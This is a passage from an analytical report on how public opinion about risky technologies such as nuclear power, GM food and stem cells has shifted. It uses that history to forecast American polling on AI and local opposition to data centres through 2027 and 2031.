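| Control over the risk (1 = none, 7 = full) | 3.73 | 4.32 |
| Dread (1 = people are calm about it, 7 = great dread) | 2.85 | 2.84 |

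People had come to see the risks as older, better known and easier to control, but they dreaded them just as much. Nuclear power is the clearest example. It was an outlier on the "unknown" dimension in 1978 and ranked only tenth by 2013, but it still had the highest dread score of the thirty risks, 5.28 out of 7. On average, participants wanted it about two and a half times safer.

Familiarity therefore did not make nuclear power, or hazards in general, seem safe. At equal levels of dread, participants in 2013 rated better-known hazards as slightly riskier than less familiar ones. Ratings of vaccination, though the technology is much older than the study, had moved towards both dread and "unknown", a shift that Fox-Glassman and Weber link to vocal public doubts about vaccines.

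The fall in the share of risks that people wanted lowered is harder to interpret. Some hazards had become less deadly. The share of Americans who smoked, for example, fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011. But the League's members, whom the original researchers described as "generally liberal, environmentally minded", may have set stricter standards than people on Mechanical Turk. With about 75 people in each study, from such different groups, the comparison can't separate these explanations.

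In a larger repeat, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokolowska and Rey (2025) asked 382 people about 24 hazards, including newer ones such as global warming and fake news. Dread and "unknown" again appeared in the averages, but individual ratings gave the two dimensions only modest support. This is a more basic difficulty for the theory, which explains well why the public fears nuclear power more than bicycles but is much less able to explain why a particular person's fear of nuclear power changes.

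People may also learn less from experience than the theory assumes. *Public perception of risk*, a 2004 review for the British government, points out that people's experience of a hazard is usually selective and incomplete, and that they tend to interpret it to fit what they already believe. The American polls on AI are consistent with this view, since worry has not eased as use has grown.

### Feeling

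People tend to rate whatever they find useful as safe, even though many useful things are dangerous. One explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both usefulness and safety from a general feeling of liking or disliking. If so, news about a technology's benefits should change how risky it seems, even if the news contains nothing about risk.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, used two experiments to test whether people judge risks and benefits by feeling. In one, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items. About half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating, because time pressure should make people rely more on feeling. The average correlation between an item's perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.37 among these students and −0.12 among the others. For nuclear power,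 the correlations were −0.30 and −0.07, respectively.

In the other experiment, 219 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Depending on the group, the passages presented either the risk or the benefit as high or low. A reassuring passage about nuclear safety lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not discuss benefits.

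Many of the people behind those averages did not react as predicted. The passage moved the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of 657 attempts. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how each kind of passage changed the rating it did not discuss, in points on a ten-point scale.

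| Argument of the passage | Rating it did not discuss | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was that learning a technology was less useful did not make people think it more dangerous, and the original experiment had also shown hints of this. Support in polls can therefore fall because a technology seems less needed, even if fear has not risen. In the Swiss panel after Fukushima, for instance, supporters became opponents mainly because they saw less benefit.

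The experiments show that information about either risk or benefit changes people's judgement of the other, but not that feeling connects the two. Efendic and colleagues note that people might be reasoning from one rating to the other, or might read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". In both studies, people gave their second ratings right after reading the information, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next yearly poll.

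Feelings about a technology can also spread to things connected with it. In experiments by Folwarczny (2025), people thought products made using nuclear energy were less healthy because they seemed riskier.

People who know little about a technology may judge it by how much they like science in general. Besley found that attitudes to science were among the most consistent predictors of Americans' and Europeans' views on nanotechnology. The 24-country survey *Conditional Values* found the same for AI in 2026.

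### Trust

People who can't check a technology's safety themselves have to decide whether to trust those in charge of it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over risk come less from public ignorance than from distrust, and that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 college students how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant near their home. Bad news had much more effect than good news. The only event that raised trust strongly was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the power to shut the plant down.

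Several things could produce this imbalance. An accident is a visible event that journalists report, while a year of safe operation is not. People also tend to find bad news more believable than good news.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 Britons about GM food and also found that bad news affected trust more than good news did. They asked whether prior beliefs played a part. People who already oppose GM food have a reason to believe bad news about it and doubt good news, so part of what looks like fragile trust may be existing opposition. The psychologists Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that the imbalance shrinks when the information is less specific and when people see less danger to life or health.

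These studies measured reactions to single events, most of them imaginary. Polls over longer periods show that trust can return fairly quickly. European trust in the biotechnology industry recovered strongly in the decade after the BSE crisis, but support for GM food did not recover with it.

Trust may matter mainly in particular circumstances, such as when a hazard is nearby. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed the research and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. *The role of trust in the affective evaluation of novel risks* (2009) examined attitudes to storing carbon dioxide underground. People's attitudes to a nearby storage site seemed to rest on trust and feeling alone, but when they considered storage in general, they also weighed its benefits. This could help to explain why some people support nuclear power for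 their country but oppose a plant in their own area.

Trust also seems to affect hope more than fear. Besley describes a Swiss study of food made with nanotechnology in which people who trusted scientists and regulators saw more benefits, but only trust in companies was linked to lower perceived risk. In the Ipsos data on AI, trust in government was similarly linked to excitement but not to nervousness.

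Almost all of this evidence comes from single surveys, as Siegrist points out, and these can't show whether trust in a technology's makers leads people to like the technology or the other way around. The trust experiments avoid this problem, but they measure only trust, not whether people who lose it go on to reject the technology.

### News coverage

The American sociologist Allan Mazur argued in the early 1980s that opposition to a disputed technology rises and falls with the amount of media coverage, even if the coverage is balanced. He reasoned that people become cautious when they see experts arguing about a danger. His evidence came from nuclear power and the fluoridation of drinking water, where opposition had grown in the same periods as coverage.

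Timing alone can't show whether news coverage changes public opinion, because an accident produces both news and alarm, and editors print more about subjects that already worry their readers. A better test is to give people balanced information and see whether their opinions change, as two studies of nanotechnology did.

Studies disagree about the effect of balanced information. In the 2008 Hart poll, a short balanced statement produced more new pessimists than new optimists, which supports Mazur. In the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, balanced information left the average rating unchanged but pushed people with different values apart.

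The results may differ because many people in the Hart poll started with no opinion, and some of them became worried when they first heard of possible risks. Kahan's participants all had to place themselves on a four-point scale, with or without the information, so the study could not show undecided people becoming pessimists. If this explanation is right, Mazur's effect would be strongest when a technology first becomes news and weak once most people have a view.

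The content of the coverage also affects opinion. Besley describes a telephone experiment in which Americans each heard one of ten descriptions of nanotechnology. Descriptions that covered only risks or only benefits shifted people's view of how the two compare.

Evidence from outside the laboratory gives Mazur's claim mixed support. Nanotechnology received little coverage and caused little alarm, though Besley found no evidence that the news media were driving opinion. Worry about AI jumped in 2023, when coverage surged, but the warnings of September 2026 did not raise the share of Americans who expected AI to cause harm in daily life. In Germany, worry lasted much longer after Chernobyl than after Fukushima, although newspaper coverage faded at the same speed.

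The German case suggests that what people do after the first reports matters more than the volume of reporting. Researchers who study the "social amplification of risk" similarly hold that officials, campaigners, journalists and friends all strengthen or weaken the signals people receive about a hazard. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, criticise this research for treating low public trust as a defect. A public that reacts strongly to news about a badly run company may be judging it correctly.

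### Party and other elite cues

Few people have time to study a new technology, so they may adopt the opinion of a party or leader they already support. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested this in experiments published in 2003, in which American students judged a generous or a strict welfare programme. When told nothing about the parties, liberal students preferred the generous programme and conservative students the strict one. When they learned which programme their party supported, they tended to back it, whether it was generous or strict.

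Party cues have less influence when people know more about the policy. The political scientist John Bullock found that reading a reasonable description of a policy affected participants' views at least as much as the parties' positions did. Outside experiments, though, people seldom read such descriptions of reactor licensing or AI regulation, so party cues may influence them more.

Two cases show this process in real politics. The party gap over stem cells opened mainly after the 2004 campaign, and Republicans and Democrats switched places in their trust in AI regulation after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. No other proposed cause predicts a switch at that moment.

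Cues from political leaders seem to divide the public more than they move it as a whole. When the parties changed places on AI, their shifts cancelled out and the national figure hardly changed. Leaders can shift the national average when both parties send the same signal, as may have happened recently when Democratic leaders endorsed nuclear power. But the parties' support for nuclear power also moved together in years when their leaders did not agree, so something other than shared cues moved opinion in those years.

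People of different parties can also react differently to the same facts without cues from politicians. In an experiment in the 2006 Hart poll, which Besley reviews, people read a few paragraphs of basic information about nanotechnology, a subject politicians had said almost nothing about by then. Republicans, men and people educated beyond high school were more likely than others to move from having no view to expecting more benefits than risks. A gap between parties is therefore weak evidence that their leaders shaped opinion, unless the gap opens or reverses soon after those leaders take sides.

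### Need and price

When electricity is scarce or expensive, the benefits of a power station are easier to see. People may then accept a risk they had rejected, or come to see it as smaller, as the affect heuristic predicts. One passage in Finucane's experiment described much the same benefits that people notice in an energy crisis, namely that nuclear power does not depend on imported oil and can meet growing demand for electricity. In the 2022 repeat, such passages lowered perceived risk by 0.62 points across the three technologies.

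The best evidence outside the laboratory of what changes opinion comes from Japan, where support for restarting reactors jumped as energy prices climbed after 2021. Support was already rising in early 2022, months before Prime Minister Fumio Kishida raised the idea of building new reactors, so the government's change of policy can't have started the rise.

American opinion also fits this pattern. Support for nuclear power peaked when oil was expensive and fell when it was cheap. People who call energy a very serious problem are also more likely to strongly favour nuclear power, though something else might explain both opinions.

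The main difficulty is that energy prices have gone through only a few large cycles since regular polling began, and other things changed during each one. The link also didn't hold in reverse after 2022, when Americans became less worried about energy but support for nuclear power kept rising. People who accept a technology in a crisis may keep supporting it afterward, although support for nuclear power fell when energy became cheap before 2016. Need can probably start a change in opinion, but it is a less reliable guide to how long the change will last.

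Need also works differently outside energy, where a benefit seems to count for more when people can imagine needing it themselves. The promise of less pesticide in orchards raised European support for a GM apple only a little, whereas IVF, which offered infertile couples a child of their own, was popular almost at once.

### Generations

Researchers measure cohort replacement by grouping respondents by birth year and following each generation from survey to survey. The surveys can sample different people, as long as each sample represents the generation fairly.

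Let s be a generation's share of the adult population and p the percentage of that generation who favour a technology. National support is the sum of s × p over all generations. The change between two surveys then divides exactly into two parts:

change = Σ (average s × change in p) + Σ (change in s × average p)

A change in national opinion is the sum of change within generations, which includes everyone who changed their mind, and cohort replacement. Suppose the older generation shrinks from 60% to 40% of adults while its support rises from 30% to 35%, and the younger generation grows from 40% to 60% while its support rises from 60% to 65%. National support then rises 11 points, from 42% to 53%. Change within generations accounts for 5 of those points (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5), and replacement accounts for 6 (0.2 × 62.5 − 0.2 × 32.5).

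Repeated surveys cannot by themselves separate the effects of age, period and generation, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. If young adults are unusually worried about AI in 2026, that could be a lasting trait of their generation or a result of being young when entry-level jobs seem insecure. Only later surveys of the same generation can help to tell these explanations apart, and even then researchers must make an assumption about how ageing affects opinion. When each survey questions different people, the averages also hide changes of opinion in opposite directions.

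Cohort replacement alone is too slow to explain many shifts in opinion. About 1.5% of adults are new each year, so even if every newcomer favoured a technology and everyone who died had opposed it, support could rise by only about 1.5 percentage points a year.

| Change | Size | Most that replacement could explain |
|---|---|---|
| US, more concerned than excited about AI, December 2022 to summer 2023 | 14 points | 1 point |
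| Japan, support for restarting reactors, 2021–2023 | about 20 points | 3 points |
| US, support for nuclear power (Gallup), 2016–2025 | 17 points | 13.5 points |

Real generations never differ this much, so the true contributions were far smaller.

Generational replacement can matter a great deal over longer periods. American opposition to IVF fell from 28% in 1978 to 10% in 2024. People who were already adults in 1978 were at least 64 by 2024 and made up roughly a quarter of the adult population. If 28% of them still opposed IVF, opposition among younger adults must have been only about 4% to bring the total to 10%. That is possible but rather low, so some of the older group had probably changed their minds, unless the youngest adults of 1978 were less opposed from the start.

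### Ranking the causes

The table ranks the causes by the strength of the evidence that they change opinion over time, strongest first. The ranking is a judgement, and the middle places are close.

| Cause | Evidence that it changes opinion | Can anyone observe it before opinion moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Need and price | Experiments, timing in two countries and differences between individuals agree, but there are few cases | Yes, from energy prices, though the prices are hard to predict |
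| Elite cues | Experiments and well-timed party splits, with little effect on national averages | Partly, because leaders announce their positions and elections have fixed dates |
| Feeling | A large repeated experiment, but only over minutes | No, because it takes a survey to measure it |
| Cohort replacement | Certain in principle, but too slow to explain any of the sudden shifts | Yes, years ahead, from the views of different generations |
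| News coverage | Conflicting experiments and mixed records over time | Partly, but coverage often rises with opinion |
| Trust | Strong correlations, but GM food stayed unpopular after trust returned | Rarely, since polls usually measure trust and opinion together |
| Dread and unfamiliarity | Good at explaining which hazards people fear, poor at explaining change | Yes, but it predicts the level of fear and not when it will change |

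Dread ranks last only because this ranking covers causes of changes in opinion. It would rank near the top for predicting which of two technologies people will fear more.

The table omits accidents because they act through several of these causes at once. Chernobyl, which pollsters could not have foreseen, increased dread, damaged trust and filled the newspapers within days. It moved opinion further than any other single event in the polls on the five technologies.

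## Forecasting public opinion about AI

Polls about AI can help forecast later polls, such as the share of Americans who will say in 2027 that AI concerns them. They can also help forecast what people and institutions will do, including the laws they pass, the products they buy and the things they build. The history of older technologies shows how well public opinion predicts such actions.

### What opinion foretold about reactors, crops and stem cells

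American utilities ordered about 40 nuclear reactors in 1973, 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, and supporters of new plants still clearly outnumbered opponents in 1976. Orders fell mainly for economic reasons. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while interest rates and construction costs rose.

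The reverse happened thirty years later. Companies applied to build more than 25 reactors between 2007 and 2009, and support for nuclear power in Gallup's series peaked at 62% in 2010. Only two of those reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have started operating. Cheap gas and rising costs stopped most of the others.

Opinion was a better guide to votes. In 1976 seven states voted on proposals to restrict nuclear power, and all seven rejected them. Opinion also mattered a great deal at some sites. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but Suffolk County decided in 1983 that residents could not evacuate safely, and the plant closed without operating commercially.

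In Europe, opinion on GM food matched the law on GM crops fairly well. In 2015 the EU began to let member states ban the growing of GM crops it had approved. France, Greece, Germany and Austria, where support for GM food had been between 10% and 23% in 2010, all chose a ban. Spain, Finland and England did not. Support in 2010 had been 35% in Spain, 30% in Finland and 44% in Britain as a whole. But opinion may not have been the only reason. Spanish farmers already grew GM maize and a ban would have hurt them, whereas it had little downside for most other governments.

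Polls about GM food were a poor guide to what shoppers would buy. In 1996 the British supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée. It sold well for two years, but sales fell after bad publicity in 1998, and the supermarkets withdrew it in 1999. A research project led from King's College London and funded by the European Commission studied shoppers in ten EU countries and concluded in 2008 that most people did not avoid GM products where shops sold them, whatever they had told interviewers. Few shops did, though, and hostile opinion kept GM food off the shelves mainly by worrying retailers.

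Decisions on stem cell funding sometimes went against the polls. Most Americans wanted the government to ease or end its limits on funding. Congress passed bills to do so in 2006 and 2007, but President Bush vetoed both, and the limits stayed until 2009. In 2004, 59% of California voters approved borrowing $3 billion for the research. But some people who approve of research don't want to pay for it. New Jersey's voters refused to borrow $450 million in 2007, when the share of Americans who found the research morally acceptable reached 64%.

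In several of these cases, public opinion had the most effect where a single body could refuse the technology without losing much, such as a county, a supermarket chain or a government with no GM farmers. Local councils have similar power over the data centers that AI depends on.

### Reactors and data centres next door

Data centres house the computers that run AI systems, and they need land, water and a great deal of electricity. In March 2026 Gallup asked 1,000 Americans whether they would favour or oppose a nuclear plant in their area, and asked the same about an AI data centre.

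| March 2026 | Nuclear plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Favour | 45% | 27% |
| Oppose | 53% | 71% |
| Strongly oppose | 34% | 48% |
| Oppose, Republicans | 43% | 63% |
| Oppose, independents | 54% | 74% |
| Oppose, Democrats | 57% | 75% |

Opposition to a local nuclear plant was at its lowest since Gallup first asked in 2001, when 63% were opposed. The data centre question was new, so there are no earlier results to compare.

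Most people who oppose a data centre have reasons that have little to do with AI itself. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that, in a follow-up survey in April, half of opponents mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned traffic, land use or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher electricity bills. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs. The 71% opposition to local data centres is therefore a poor measure of how people feel about AI. It is also well above the 52% who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI, so many people without strong worries about the technology must oppose a data centre nearby.

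Local governments have acted on this opposition, passing 173 moratoriums (temporary bans) on data centres in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments restricting data centres before any developer has proposed one. Boise, Idaho, did this in November, when it had no applications for large data centres.

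The midterm elections on 3 November confirmed that voters felt the same way. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 local measures decided by then had ended in tighter controls. Towns that vote on data centres are probably those with the most organised opposition, so the result exaggerates national feeling. Even so, it contrasts sharply with the nuclear votes of 1976.

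Organisations that track opposition to data center projects count different things. Data Center Watch (2026), a tracker that sells its reports, found 833 active opposition groups at the end of March, up from 396 three months earlier. By its count, opposition delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune (2026)) and 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second (TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026)). Another firm, Relae, counted only cancellations and found 16 in the third quarter, worth about $64 billion, compared with 7 a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren (2026)) reports that local governments refused permission for seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

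Local bans on data centers have had little effect on total construction so far. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. In October, about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoriums (a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt). The firm expected delays to only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Most of the bans did not apply to the project's site, came too late, or covered a permit that the developer already had or did not yet need.

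Opposition could have a larger effect on 2028, because developers have not started building most of that year's capacity. The audit left out Texas, which stopped issuing some environmental permits in September. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts that Texas will provide nearly 30% of the capacity the United States adds in 2028. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor, has pledged an immediate moratorium until the legislature protects Texans (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Barkin and colleagues estimate that waiting for the legislature would make the freeze last eight months to a year.

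Reactor orders stopped for economic reasons while the public still approved of nuclear power. The public disapproves of data centres, but companies still have the money and motive to build them. A fall in demand for AI would probably stop more data centres than any vote. As long as companies are able and willing to build, opposition is more likely to relocate projects, delay them and raise their cost than to end construction.

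### Published forecasts of AI opinion

Few people have published forecasts of AI polls, and fewer have checked them. The most detailed test is in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022), which compares predictions by users of the forecasting website Metaculus with the results of a survey of 1,232 Americans. The Sentience Institute, a research group, ran the survey in late 2021, and the forecasters had not seen the results when they made their predictions.

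| Share who said yes or agreed | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could ever be sentient | 39% | 27–51% | 35% |
| Support a global ban on developing sentient AI | 24% | 13–38% | 58% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 15% | 8–25% | 37% |
| AI welfare is one of the most important social issues | 4% | 2–7% | 30% |
| AI may harm future generations | 66% | 53–78% | 69% |

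The forecasters did well on two questions and very badly on three. The last four results leave out people who chose "no opinion", which the forecasters may not have expected. Including them lowers the three worst-predicted results to about 48%, 32% and 27%, still far above the forecasts. The question format is a likelier explanation for the gap, because people often agree with a statement that an interviewer puts to them, and saying that AI welfare is among the world's most important issues doesn't commit them to doing anything.

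The institute's own researchers predicted 77 results and gave each an 80% range, so they expected about 62 to fall inside, but only 53 did. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have needed to be about a quarter wider to contain 80% of the results.

Forecasters overestimated how prominent technology would become as a public concern in 2025. At the end of 2024, a survey asked 421 people, most with some experience in AI, what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, in answer to an open question, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 2% and an actual figure of about 0.6%. The starting figure was about 0.4%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Some of those who expected a much higher figure thought that job losses and safety worries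 would make AI prominent. Three-quarters of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%, and people with such worries may overestimate how many others share them.

The lesson of both errors is that many people will agree that AI is a serious concern when a pollster raises it, but few raise it themselves. Eileen Yam, who directs science research at Pew, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that 95% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI, but that it was not "very front of mind" for them, so pollsters had to design their questions carefully.

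The 96 forecasters on the current Metaculus question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* expect 11.7% on the open question in January 2028, almost twenty times the 2025 figure. The fight over data centres makes a rise likely, but the previous forecast suggests that this one is too high.

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has had two questions on whether the share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more good than harm would rise. In a snapshot of *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2025, according to Gallup*, traders gave a 44% chance of a rise from 13%, but the share fell to 12%. In *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup*, they gave a 33% chance of a rise, and the share fell to 9%. Traders correctly thought a rise was less likely than not both times, but the markets had only 8 and 12 traders. A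 busier market, *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, concerns the last YouGov poll of 2026. Its traders gave about an 85% chance that more people would see mainly drawbacks than mainly benefits.

### A forecast for 2027

Pew's question on whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life is the best one to forecast because Pew has used the same wording since December 2022. In June 2026, 52% of respondents were more concerned, so a persistence forecast for summer 2027 is also 52%.

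The persistence forecast, which predicts that the next reading will match the last, has done better than following the trend by assuming that each change will repeat. Repeating the 2023 jump would have given a forecast of 66% for 2024, but the result was 51%. Over the last four readings, the trend forecast missed by an average of almost 8 points, while the persistence forecast missed by 4.5. Nearly all of the persistence forecast's error came from the 2023 jump.

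The next step is to put a range around the 52%. Each range below should contain the 2027 result four times out of five.

The first source of uncertainty is sampling error. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points at the 95% level for the June survey of 3,488 adults. If the 2027 sample is about the same size, the margin on the difference between the two surveys is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points at the 95% level and 1.7 points at the 80% level. Even if nobody changed their mind, the 2027 result could easily be anywhere from 50% to 54%.

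Opinion may also drift. The four small changes in the series, of 1, 1, 1 and 2 points, are about as large as sampling error alone would produce, so opinion may not have drifted in those years, though four changes are too few to be sure. Allowing for a real change of up to 2 points in either direction widens the range to 49–55%.

Jumps are the hardest part to forecast. One of the five intervals between Pew's readings contained a jump, which suggests a chance of about one in five for the next interval. Pew's jump was upward, but the share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025 and then rose 8. A reasonable forecast is a 10% chance of a jump in each direction, of between 6 and 16 points, which includes the size of Pew's 14-point jump in 2023.

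| What the range allows for | 80% range for summer 2027 |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | 50–54% |
| Sampling error and drift | 49–55% |
| Sampling error, drift and a jump | 47–57% |

The final range is only a little wider because a jump in either direction has a 10% chance, so most jumps fall outside it. The chance of a result of 62% or more is about 6%, as is the chance of 42% or less. Those figures are more useful than the 80% range to someone who needs to prepare for surprises.

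### The range for 2031

Polling on older technologies helps show how much opinion about AI might change by 2031. Gallup's figure for nuclear power changed by an average of 4.5 points between readings about two years apart and 6.9 points over ten years, which suggests about 5.7 points over five. If changes follow a bell curve, 80% of them are smaller than 1.6 times the average, or about 9 points here. That gives an 80% range of 43–61% for 2031.

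European opinion of biotechnology was less stable. The index of optimism changed by an average of 13.9 points between surveys and 18.5 over ten years, or roughly 15.6 over five. The index counts each change of sides twice, so the five-year change is equivalent to about 7.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives a margin of 12.5 points and a range of about 40–64%.

Another approach is to repeat the one-year forecast five times, as if each year were independent. This gives a range of 37–67%, which probably overstates the uncertainty, since opinion in the long series tended to reverse some of its earlier movement.

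A range of 38–66% is a sensible compromise. It is closer to the wider estimates because worry about AI has already jumped once, and because the Sentience Institute's researchers, who knew the subject well, made their ranges too narrow. The central forecast is still 52%, since the record gives no good reason to expect a rise rather than a fall.

The balance of opinion can be forecast with more confidence. In 2026 only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. Even in 2021, when people were friendliest to AI, the concerned outnumbered the excited by two to one. The chance that the excited will outnumber the concerned in Pew's 2031 survey is probably below 5%.

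These forecasts apply only if Pew keeps the same question, wording and method. Changing any of them could move the result as much as several years of real change in opinion would.

### Events that would change the forecast

The sizes in the next table are judgements based on the history of older technologies and the first years of AI polling. They refer to the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI.

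| Event | Direction | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accident in the United States with AI as the clear cause | Up | 5 to 15 points, with up to half fading within a year |
| Similar accident abroad | Up | 0 to 5 points |
| Large, visible job losses | Up | 3 to 8 points, over a few years |
| Benefits that people notice in their own lives | Down | 0 to 5 points, slowly |
| Sharper division between the parties | Either | Close to 0 nationally, but large within each party |

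The estimate for accidents draws on Three Mile Island, whose initial effect on opinion had partly faded within nine months. The table shows a small effect for foreign accidents because Americans hardly reacted to Fukushima in Gallup's poll a year later. But software is less tied to one place than a reactor, so Americans might react to an AI accident abroad as if it had happened at home if they used the same system. Warnings alone seem to have less effect than accidents. The warnings of September 2026 did not raise the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life.

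Expecting AI to cause job losses has not been enough to make Americans much more worried about it. Between 2024 and 2026, the share telling Pew Research Center that AI will lead to fewer jobs rose by 7 points, while general concern about AI rose by only 1. Actual losses could increase worry more, because most workers still think their own jobs are safe, and worry has the most room to grow among them.

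Personal benefits have so far done little to reduce worry about AI, which held steady as ChatGPT use spread. A cure or treatment that people credited to AI might have more effect than a better chatbot. IVF won wide approval almost immediately after the first IVF birth, and Americans already expect more from AI in medical research than in most other areas.

Party division would mainly change who is worried. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from a national survey that AI was not a polarised issue, though the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If the presidency changes party in January 2029, Republicans and Democrats may well swap positions on AI again, so a forecast for either party alone should have a much wider range than the national one. A message shared by both parties could move the national figure, and the data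 centre campaigns came close to one. Of the 20 candidates for governor whom Barkin and colleagues examined, nine wanted a pause in construction and eleven wanted conditions on it, and each group was split about evenly between the parties.

### Whether AI is different

Forecasts based on nuclear power and GM food assume that opinion of AI will behave somewhat like opinion of those technologies. There are good reasons to doubt this. The most common are speed, daily use and the effect on work.

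Worry about AI rose by 14 points in less than eight months, which is unusually fast for a shift in opinion without a disaster. European optimism about biotechnology took eight years to reach its lowest point. Opposition to nuclear power in Yugoslavia rose faster than worry about AI, by 36 points within three months, but that followed the Chernobyl disaster.

People also use AI themselves, unlike nuclear reactors. Daily contact could make opinion more stable, because people can rely on their own experience, or less stable, because a bad experience affects them directly. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly, and 58% had little or no trust in it. Mobile phones and GM ingredients are partial precedents, since people kept using phones and eating GM ingredients while many of them worried about the risks.

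AI's effect on work is harder to compare, because none of the other four technologies threatened the jobs of a large share of the population. Computers are the closest comparison. They changed office work throughout Europe, yet Europeans stayed very optimistic about them and seem to have judged them by how they benefited. Opinion of AI might follow the same course if most people whose work it changes keep a job, but a large fall in employment would have no precedent in these surveys.

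AI is also changing faster than nuclear power, and this difference may matter more than the others. A nuclear plant in 2025 does much the same thing as one in 1994, but AI in 2026 can do far more than it could in 2021. Pew's respondents have answered the same question while AI itself changed, so the past stability of their answers is weaker evidence that the answers will remain stable.

The best evidence against treating AI as a special case comes from a poll question first asked in 1987. Over the next 36 years AI changed greatly, but the share of Americans who expected it to do more harm than good hardly moved. People may form a general view of thinking machines that depends little on what the machines can do. They also seem increasingly confident in their views, which may make those views harder to change. Gallup (2026) found that the share who call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable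 about AI rose from 60% to 68% in a year.

On balance, the differences justify a wider range for 2031 but not a different central forecast, because each of them could push opinion either way.

### Polls as evidence of danger

Polls about public worry are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the most serious risks depend on things that few people can observe, such as what unreleased systems can do and whether their developers can control them. Most respondents rely on news reports, people they trust and their feelings about technology in general.

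In the Pew series, worry about AI follows the technology only loosely. Concern was no higher in 2026 than in 2023, although over those three years AI systems went from answering questions to doing whole days of skilled work with little supervision. That change may have made AI more dangerous, or better safeguards may have made up for it. The 14-point jump in concern before this period came within a few months, when nobody had measured a comparable rise in danger.

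Public opinion about older technologies has erred in both directions. Americans worried less than scientists about pollution and health problems from nanotechnology, but far more than scientists about the safety of GM food. The level of public worry did not show whether either technology was harmful.

Experts on AI are more optimistic about it than the public. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 47% of the AI experts it surveyed were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. It also found that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over twenty years. According to Stanford HAI, 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. These gaps do not show that the public is wrong. Experts know more about AI, but many of them also earn their living from it and may have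 chosen the field because they already liked it. They can also be optimistic about AI in daily life and still fear a rare catastrophe, which a question about excitement and concern cannot measure.

Public opinion is more informative about dangers that affect some people more than others. After Chernobyl, opposition to nuclear power rose more in the countries that received more fallout. Workers may similarly notice a hiring freeze in their field before it appears in official statistics. A rise in worry among people in one occupation, or among people just out of college, would be better evidence of a real harm than a rise in the national average.
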